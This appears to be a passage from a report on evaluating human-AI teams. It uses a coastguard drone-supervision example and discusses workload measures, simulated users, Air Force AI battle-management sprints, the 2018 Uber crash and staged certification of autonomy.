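| Workload | Ratings after a run, for example on NASA's Task Load Index, which covers mental demand, time pressure, effort and three other items | Whether the crew has capacity to spare | Whether the crew did the work well |
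| Situation awareness | Pausing the simulation, hiding the screens and asking, for example, which drone has the lowest battery | Whether the operator knows what is happening | Whether she would act on it in time |
| Trust | A questionnaire, together with a count of how often she follows correct and incorrect advice | Whether her reliance matches the system's reliability | Whether the system is reliable |

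Workload ratings are most useful when mission results are equal. Suppose crews find the same number of rafts with two screen designs, but rate their workload at 10 out of 20 with the first and 17 with the second. The second design will probably fail first when fog brings more requests, and testers can check this by adding requests. A low rating can be a bad sign, because an operator who has stopped checking routes has less to do.

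Pausing the simulation interrupts the task, and the questions show the operator what the testers consider important. If they ask about batteries once, she may watch them from then on. Testers should vary the questions and include runs without pauses. A wrong answer isn't always a problem, because she may not memorise battery levels she can read from the screen in a second.

The NRC guide includes workload and situation awareness but doesn't list trust, which the Pentagon's Manual 5000.100 requires. A trust score means little by itself. If an operator's score rises while she catches fewer seeded errors, she has come to trust the drones too much. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2024 review which found that trust in an AI teammate tends to fall over time, because people expect too much of the AI at first. A questionnaire after one session may therefore be a poor measure of trust six months later.

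The coastguard should generally use mission results as its pass/fail measures and the other three as diagnostics. Collisions between drones are an exception, because a test will probably contain none. The best available warning would then be that operators often don't know where the drones are, though this is weaker evidence than a count of collisions.

### Choosing which tasks to repeat

Crew time also limits how well testers can establish whether a team beats both the person alone and the AI alone. An organisation that already uses the team sees only the team's results. To learn how a person or the AI would have done alone, it has to repeat tasks, and an expert's time is expensive. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Beyond "AI Helps Humans"*, propose a method called TEAM-DESIGN for choosing which tasks to repeat:

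1. Run a small set of pilot tasks all three ways, with the team, the person alone and the AI alone.
2. Use the pilot to estimate how far the team is ahead of each alternative, and how well information about a task, such as its running time, predicts what each alternative would have achieved.
3. Give every task in the main test two probabilities, one for a repeat by the person alone and one for a repeat by the AI alone.
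4. Draw the repeats at random from those probabilities, and carry them out.
5. Predict the missing results, and use the repeats to correct the predictions. A repeat that had a probability of 0.2 stands for five tasks, so its correction counts five times.
6. Conclude that the team is better only if the lower confidence limits of both its gains are above the required minimum.

The probability in step 3 is

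q = √(λs ÷ (ηd²c))

with a small minimum and a maximum of 1. Here s is the expected squared error in predicting the missing result, c is the cost of a repeat, and d is how far the team's estimated gain lies above the required minimum, adjusted so that it can't be zero. The weight λ divides attention between the two comparisons, and η keeps spending within the budget. A task with four times the expected squared error is twice as likely to be repeated, and one that costs four times as much is half as likely. A smaller gap d also raises the probability, so more of the budget goes to the comparison that is harder to settle.

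Khosravi and Huo tested the method on simulated tasks against two simpler plans. Neyman allocation, a standard method, considers uncertainty and cost but not how close each comparison is. The other plan spreads the repeats evenly. The table shows how often each plan led to the conclusion that the team beats both alternatives:

| Simulated situation | TEAM-DESIGN | Neyman | Even spread |
|---|---|---|---|
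| One comparison is much harder | 77.1% | 65.1% | 65.8% |
| Both are similarly hard | 39.1% | 44.4% | 43.7% |
| One is harder, and human repeats cost five times as much | 57.9% | 54.1% | 45.2% |
| The team is no better than the person alone | 3.6% | 4.6% | 4.8% |

In the last row, where the conclusion is false, all three plans stay below the intended limit of 5 per cent. The second row shows TEAM-DESIGN's main weakness, which is that it does worse than the standard method when neither comparison is clearly harder.

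The pilot also adds to the cost of the test. In the simulations, it had 500 tasks with two extra runs each, or 1,000 extra runs in total. The main test's budget, which didn't include the pilot, covered about 1,200 when both kinds of repeat cost the same.

The method was also tested on data from a real chest X-ray study, with the averages shifted to make the decision close. With a fifth of the budget needed to repeat everything, the typical error in the harder comparison was 0.0104, compared with 0.0157 for Neyman allocation. But the true gain was only about 0.01, so even the smaller error was about as large as the gain.

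The proof that false conclusions stay below 5 per cent assumes independent tasks. In the X-ray data the same radiologists read many cases, so the proof doesn't strictly apply. The coastguard would have the same problem if one crew did several runs. It would also need different operators each time it repeated a search of the same stretch of sea, because the previous ones would remember where the raft was.

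Khosravi and Huo also reanalysed six sets of results from two studies, one of chest X-rays and one of skin cancer. In all six, clinicians with AI did better on average than clinicians alone but worse than the AI alone. In two of the six, the gain over clinicians alone was small enough to be chance. In a coding benchmark, people working with the agent solved 31.11 per cent of tasks, compared with 18.89 per cent for people alone and 0.67 per cent for the agent alone.

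### Testing with stand-ins first

Kulveit and colleagues propose three tiers of evaluation to keep costs down. Developers would first test the AI alone, then with simulated people, and finally with real participants when the system is close to deployment. Developers would use the simulations only for screening and early design work, because simulated people probably show too little of the bias, fatigue, emotion and variety of real ones.

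Several recent studies directly compare simulated users with people. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026), 451 people played customers of an airline or a shop in 165 tasks from τ-bench, a test for customer-service agents. Then 31 language models played the customers in the same tasks. The agent succeeded in 63.6 per cent of conversations with people and in up to 77.8 per cent with simulated customers.

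The simulated customers were easier to serve than the human ones. They gave more information at the start, were more polite and complained less about mistakes. Among people's messages, 29 per cent were short, compared with only 1 per cent of those from the model GPT-4o. More capable models weren't reliably more realistic. When the researchers instructed one model to behave more like the people, some of its habits became more realistic, but its overall similarity to people fell. The human customers were also playing a part, so somebody trying to recover her own money might be less patient still.

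The results also depend on which stand-in testers choose. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) kept the agent the same and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on the shop tasks ranged from 67.0 to 75.9 per cent. On a sample of 18 tasks, simulated customers were a poorer guide to results for American speakers of African American Vernacular English (AAVE) than for speakers of Standard American English (SAE). The agent succeeded with 39.4 per cent of AAVE speakers and 50.6 per cent of SAE speakers, a difference that a test with one standard simulated customer would hide.

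On the tasks where the agent had always failed with simulated customers, it succeeded with 30.8 per cent of American participants. Some of that difference may be chance, because the researchers sorted tasks by only five simulated runs each, and an agent can fail five times in a row at a task it sometimes completes. But the result shows that simulated customers don't always make an agent look better than real people do.

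*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) found a larger gap. In the study, 1,298 people in Britain read medical scenarios and said what might be wrong and what to do. Three language models working alone named a relevant condition in 94.9 per cent of cases. People using the same models did so in less than 34.5 per cent, and did worse than people who used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine. Simulated patients did better than the real participants, and the two groups' results were only weakly correlated.

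One likely reason is that people leave out information. In 16 of 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues examined, the first message gave only part of the necessary information, whereas the simulated customers in the τ-bench study tended to give too much. The models in the medical study are old, and newer ones may ask better questions, but testers would still need real people to find out.

For the search drones, a simulated operator could be a simple program that answers each request after a random delay. Thousands of inexpensive runs would show whether the drones keep their distance when requests pile up, and which combinations of fog, poor links and low batteries cause the longest waits. They wouldn't show whether a tired human operator would recognise a swimmer.

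More simulated runs don't solve that problem, because a single simulated operator is like a single crew. If runs by the same crew have a correlation of 0.3, a thousand of them provide about as much evidence about crews in general as three independent runs. A simulated crew also may not resemble any real one. Zhou and colleagues recommend comparing systems broadly in simulation and then having people repeat a smaller set of tasks that includes easy and hard ones. The coastguard could use simulated operators to compare two, three and four drones per person, and then test the two best options with real crews. Those tests should include some scenarios that the simulated operators found easy, because simulated operators that are too cooperative will hide problems in them.

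## What if the concept is incomplete or changes?

The coastguard can compare two, three and four drones per operator because its ConOps already describes what an operator does. With a new kind of system, the operator's role may not be known yet. Testers need a settled ConOps to choose events, measures and pass criteria, but people usually learn how to use a system well only by trying it. If the coastguard wrote its ConOps before anyone had supervised a drone that searches by itself, the 20-second limit for answering requests would be a guess.

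The Department of Defense warns in its guidebook on autonomous systems that good testing is nearly impossible when the requirements and ConOps have serious gaps. One cause of these gaps is that a traditional ConOps leaves out whatever a trained person would infer. A pilot ordered to search an area knows not to fly through a column of smoke, but the ConOps has to state this for a software designer.

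Adding detail can create new problems. The guidebook's example is a robot arm that must avoid objects while it picks up a tool. Engineers might write that the arm "shall not contact objects" and "shall grasp the tool", but these requirements conflict because the tool is an object. They might list the objects to avoid, but the list will never be complete. Or they might delete everything they can't test, which leaves a goal too general to design from. They could restrict the operating conditions until the requirements are easy to write, but the robot may then have to work in conditions the requirements don't cover.

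### Fix the concept first, or develop it with the system?

One answer is to settle the ConOps before testing begins. Everyone then knows what the test is about, and nobody can lower a pass mark after seeing the results. But the organisation may test a way of working that turns out to be a bad idea, and discover this when changes are expensive.

The other answer is to develop the concept and the system together through experiments. Operators try an early version, engineers change it, and both learn what the operators should do. This can reveal uses that nobody would have thought of without trying the system. But the people who helped to shape a system are poor judges of it, and criteria that change along the way can come to fit whatever the system does.

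For mission-based tests, the Department of Defense recommends defining the ConOps and tactics early and building them into the design, though it admits this is difficult when the technology is developing quickly. For experiments, it recommends plans that explore ideas, with success criteria that may change along the way. It specifies that these experiments are for discovery, not certification.

The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025) explains how test results should feed back into the concept of employment. A machine-learning model goes through many versions, and each may change how people can best use it, so the department wants testers to measure those effects during design. For example, people vary in how readily they trust AI, and some designs may make those differences worse. If tests show that only some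 operators work well with a design, the concept can restrict who uses it or require more training. Testers should also record unexpected behaviour that arises between users and the system, because the designers and the writers of the concept may need this information later.

Trying many arrangements makes the best one look better than it is. Suppose the coastguard tries seven equally good arrangements, and each measured success rate has a standard error of 5 percentage points. On average, the highest of the seven results will be about 7 points too high by chance. The coastguard can avoid this error by working in rounds. In each round, it experiments freely, writes down the most promising arrangement as a numbered version of the ConOps, sets the pass criteria, and then tests that version with crews who took no part in the experiments.

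### The Air Force's experiments

Since 2025, the US Air Force has run a series of experiments to develop AI tools alongside ways of using them, called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). The participants are air battle managers, who direct aircraft and weapons from a control centre. According to DefenseScoop's *Air Force experimenting with AI microservices during new battle management wargame series*, each sprint covers one of the many decisions they make.

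| Experiment | Decision | Main published result |
|---|---|---|
| DASH 1, spring 2025 | Which detected objects may need action | Average decision time fell to a seventh |
| DASH 2, July 2025 | Which weapon to use against a target | Software gave options in under 10 seconds, and 30 times as many as people alone |
| DASH 3, September 2025 | Which overall course of action to take | Software took under a minute and people about 19; 97% of the best software's options were valid, compared with 48% of people's |

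The result for DASH 1 comes from an Air Force researcher interviewed in Dayton Daily News' *Air Force advances AI tools*. The official account of the second sprint, the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy* (2025), describes how six companies and one military team watched crews work without AI, then built and revised their tools over two weeks. At the end, the organisers compared crews with and without the tools on speed, quantity and quality.

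According to that account, the software was as accurate as people. Major General Robert Claude, who helped to lead the series, was more cautious in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. He recalled that the software took about 8 seconds to produce ten options and the operators took 16 minutes to produce three, which is a much smaller difference in options than 30 times. He added that not all of the software's options would have worked. One kind of mistake was choosing a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

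Both accounts may be right, since software could match people who often make mistakes themselves. But the cloud problem deserved a thorough follow-up, and DASH 3 didn't provide one. In the Air Force's own report on that sprint, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*, Henley explains that the simulation couldn't fully include weather. The organisers added effects such as closed airfields by hand.

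The DASH 3 figures compare the best tools (97 per cent) with typical human performance (48 per cent). The Department of Defense warns about such comparisons in its guidebook on AI-enabled systems, because "as well as humans" could mean the average person or the best one. The best of the seven tools may have scored well partly by chance, but chance is unlikely to explain a 49-point gap. However, Henley's report doesn't give the number of crews or identify who judged whether an option was valid.

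These figures also compare software alone with people alone. One officer in DASH 3 described some of the software's plans as "80% solutions" that gave her a starting point. When the software drafts and people revise, the finished plan is the result that matters. If the software takes one minute and the crew needs ten more to check and repair its draft, the team takes 11 minutes. That is still faster than 19 minutes, but the difference is much smaller than in the published times.

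The Air Force has since moved from single decisions to several at once. In 2026 it combined tools from the first three sprints in an experiment called MASH, and Space Force members took part as operators for the first time, according to EIN Presswire's *Space Force Integrates with Air Force in AI Sprint*. The data analysis was unfinished in July, according to *USAF Sees Faster Decision-Making Speed in MASH ABMS Test* (Host, 2026). For a later sprint, ExecutiveGov's *DAF Advances AI, C2 Modernization in Latest DASH Experiment* describes a Space Force-led crew and government-owned software that lets competing companies' tools run in one test environment. Such software could make it easier to test every tool on the same problems.

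The Air Force also has an Experimental Operations Unit at Nellis Air Force Base in Nevada, which works out how pilots should use uncrewed combat aircraft that fly alongside crewed fighters. The Air Force raised it to the equivalent of a squadron in June 2025, before those aircraft had entered service. The unit uses simulation and flying, so it can change tactics while the aircraft are still in development. It is a good example of the approach, but it doesn't appear to have published measured comparisons like those from DASH, so it isn't yet evidence that the approach works.

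DASH has produced useful ideas for a ConOps and some early evidence on speed. To decide whether to put the tools into service, the Air Force would need to settle on one arrangement and test it with new crews, including on cloudy days.

### Which tests to repeat after a change

Even a settled ConOps eventually changes. Repeating every test after each change would be too expensive, but repeating only the tests that mention the changed item would miss problems.

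Testers can start with the tests that the traceability record links to each changed clause. They then need to look for tests that held constant whatever has now changed. For example, the clause on returning control of a search drone doesn't mention the number of drones, but if every test of it used four, the results may not hold for eight. Finally, testers can run a small set of standard cases, called regression tests, after every change to check for unexpected failures.

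| What changes | Tests to repeat first | Problem that is easy to miss |
|---|---|---|
| AI model | Stored cases, then seeded errors with people | The new model fails where users have learned to trust the old one |
| Staffing | Response times, backup duties and full-length shifts | Somebody who left was doing a task that nobody had written down |
| Authority | Attempts to exceed the new limits, and interventions by people | Mistakes that a person used to catch now take effect |
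| Operating conditions | Error rates, radio links and fallbacks in the new conditions | Requests for help become more frequent or arrive together |

A better model can make a team worse. Gagan Bansal and colleagues demonstrated this in *Updates in Human-AI Teams* (2019), where people had learned when to trust an AI and then received an update that made different mistakes. They proposed a measure of compatibility:

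compatibility = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version gets right

Suppose the drones' old classifier is right on 900 of 1,000 pictures and a new one is right on 930. The new one gets 40 pictures wrong that the old one got right, so its compatibility is 860 ÷ 900, or about 96 per cent. It makes 30 fewer mistakes, but 40 of its 70 mistakes are on pictures where the operator has learned from experience to trust the classifier. Those 40 should be in the next seeded-error test. If the operator misses most of them, the coastguard may need to retrain her before it installs the update.

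### From four drones to eight

Suppose the coastguard buys four more drones and wants the same operator to supervise all eight. The new drones and their software are the same as the existing ones, so the ConOps seems to need only an updated drone count.

The fallback clause doesn't work for eight drones, because it provides only four holding heights, from 90 to 120 m. Eight drones spread evenly over that range would be only 4.3 m apart. If two neighbouring drones each drifted 1 m towards the other, they would be 2.3 m apart, less than the 8 m required to pass. Keeping the 10 m spacing would require heights up to 160 m, so the coastguard would have to check that the closed airspace extends that high. The number of pairs of drones that could collide would also rise from 6 to 28.

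The operator's workload is a bigger problem. The queueing model from the fan-out example, again with 360 seconds between requests and 90 seconds for each one, gives these results:

| | Four drones | Eight drones |
|---|---|---|
| Requests that wait more than 20 seconds for her attention | 48% | 91% |
| Average wait | 72 seconds | 4.9 minutes |
| Time the operator is idle | 31% | 3% |
| Drones searching, on average | 2.8 | 3.9 |

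Doubling the number of drones would increase searching by only about 40 per cent, because the drones would spend more time waiting for the operator. Adding even more wouldn't help much. The operator can handle 40 requests an hour, and each drone makes ten requests per hour of searching, so she can keep at most four searching on average. Two operators with four drones each would keep about 5.5 searching.

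This calculation takes little effort, and it shows that the proposed arrangement can't come close to answering nine in ten requests within 20 seconds. The coastguard should therefore change the concept before it recruits any crews. It could add an operator, or let drones mark unclassified objects and carry on searching.

Suppose it adds an operator and lets the two share all eight drones. The testers would have to repeat these tests:

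- the fallback, with all eight drones running out of time together
- requests and handoffs, including cases in which both operators or neither of them answers
- seeded errors, because the operators may check pictures less carefully when more requests are waiting
- the duty officer's backup role, since he may now have to replace either operator
- at least some full two-hour shifts.

The testers could probably keep the classifier's results on stored pictures, because the drones still fly at 80 m with the same cameras. They could also keep the result of the test in which one drone holds its position after the operator lets go of the controls, if the radio link is no slower. Eight drones may share a link that was designed for four, so the testers should measure its delay before they reuse any result that depends on it.

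### Uber's change from two operators to one

On 18 March 2018, a test car from Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board investigated the crash in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

About five months earlier, Uber had gone from two operators in each test car to one. Previously, one operator sat at the wheel and watched the road while the other sat alongside and recorded how the system behaved. After the change, one person did both jobs with the help of a new display.

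The car's sensors detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept changing its classification of her and didn't predict her path correctly. With 1.2 seconds left, it detected an emergency. It then delayed braking for one second, which Uber had programmed it to do to prevent hard braking for false alarms, and alerted the operator only 0.2 seconds before the impact. Uber had also set the car's factory-fitted emergency braking to switch off when Uber's system was driving. The design therefore relied on the operator to notice a hazard without an alert. The investigators found that she had been looking at her mobile phone and looked up about a second before the crash.

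A ConOps with a staffing clause would have made removing the second operator a reason to repeat tests. Testers could have put hazards in front of the car on a closed track, without any alert, and measured how often a lone operator noticed them in time. Some of those hazards would have needed to appear late in a long, uneventful shift.

If two operators each look away from the road a third of the time, independently of each other, nobody is watching for a ninth of the time, compared with a third of the time with one operator. The real effect of a second operator could have been smaller, because the second operator had other work to do, or larger, because people may be less likely to use a phone when a colleague is beside them.

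The safety board concluded that the new display had simplified monitoring, but that removing the second operator had increased the demands on the remaining one and taken away a safeguard against her inattention. It named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and listed Uber's inadequate risk assessment and poor supervision of its operators among the contributing factors. The investigation doesn't prove that a second person would have prevented the crash. When Uber resumed testing on public roads in December 2018, it put two people in each car again.

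### Extending authority one task at a time

Uber's change removed a safeguard in one step. The Department of Defense's autonomy guidebook describes task-based certification, in which an organisation extends a system's authority gradually. Evaluators approve the system for a few tasks in stated conditions and add others as evidence accumulates. They judge whether the system can perform a whole task where it will be used, and withhold approval for any task where the evidence is too weak.

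For the search drones, the steps might look like this:

| Step | What the drones may do | Evidence needed first |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Search by day, and descend below 60 m with approval | Tests of separation, handoffs and fallbacks |
| 2 | Do the same at night | Classifier results at night and tests with night crews |
| 3 | Descend to 40 m by day without approval | A review of the descents that drones requested by day |
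| 4 | Descend to 40 m at night without approval | A separate review of requests made at night |

Each step produces evidence for a later one. Suppose the drones request 400 descents by day and the operator refuses 12. The drones would have made those 12 descents if they had already had the authority. Reviewers should check whether she was right to refuse them, and also check a sample of the requests she approved, because some may have been bad. Even if all 400 requests were good and were independent of each other, reviewers could conclude with 95 per cent confidence only that fewer than 0.75 per cent of such requests are bad.

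The method has drawbacks. The department notes that realistic scenarios and good measures take a lot of work, and that judging complex tasks can be subjective. Approving actions separately also doesn't show that they are safe together. Three drones that can each descend safely alone may get in each other's way when they descend together, so that combination needs its own test. The operator also has to remember what the drones are currently allowed to do, which gets harder with every step. Her screen should show this, and testers should ask her during a run which actions still need her approval.

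An approval should also be reversible. If the coastguard installs a new classifier after step 3, it can again require approval for descents until the new version has its own track record.

### When practice departs from the document

The department expects future autonomous systems to need testing after they enter service. It recommends continuous monitoring through data logs and user reports, along with regular exercises and "red teams" that try to make the system fail. This costs money, can disrupt operations and raises privacy concerns, particularly if the logs record individual operators' behavior.

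Monitoring can also show whether people work as the ConOps describes. For the search drones, logs might reveal several kinds of departure:

| What the logs show | What it may mean | What to check |
|---|---|---|
| The operator approves many descents in under a second | She no longer looks at the pictures | Seeded errors during a busy shift |
| Drones often fly in winds above 12 metres a second | The operating conditions in the ConOps are too narrow for real searches | Separation and camera performance in stronger wind |
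| Operators work three-hour shifts | The coastguard is short of staff | Responses in the third hour |
| The duty officer answers a third of the requests | One operator isn't enough | The same workload without his help |

Good overall results could hide the last of these. If nine in ten requests get an answer within 20 seconds, the coastguard may conclude that one operator can supervise four drones, even though two people are doing the job. The operator would have to manage alone for the first time on a night when the duty officer is busy with a rescue crew.

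Some departures from the concept are improvements. The department cites the GBU-12, a laser-guided bomb designed for fixed targets such as buildings. Crews later worked out how to use it against moving vehicles. An autonomous system may have no operator who can adapt it like this during a mission, so testers would have to find out whether a new use works before anyone relies on it.

The coastguard should decide in advance who reads the logs and what will make them act, for instance more than one request in ten going unanswered in a month. Logs help only if someone reviews them. Uber's test cars had cameras facing the operator, but the safety board found that managers rarely reviewed the footage. When a reviewer finds a departure from the written ConOps, the coastguard can either enforce the ConOps or change it. If the duty officer is to keep answering requests, the coastguard has to write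 that into his role, name somebody else to deal with the rescue crews, and test the new arrangement.
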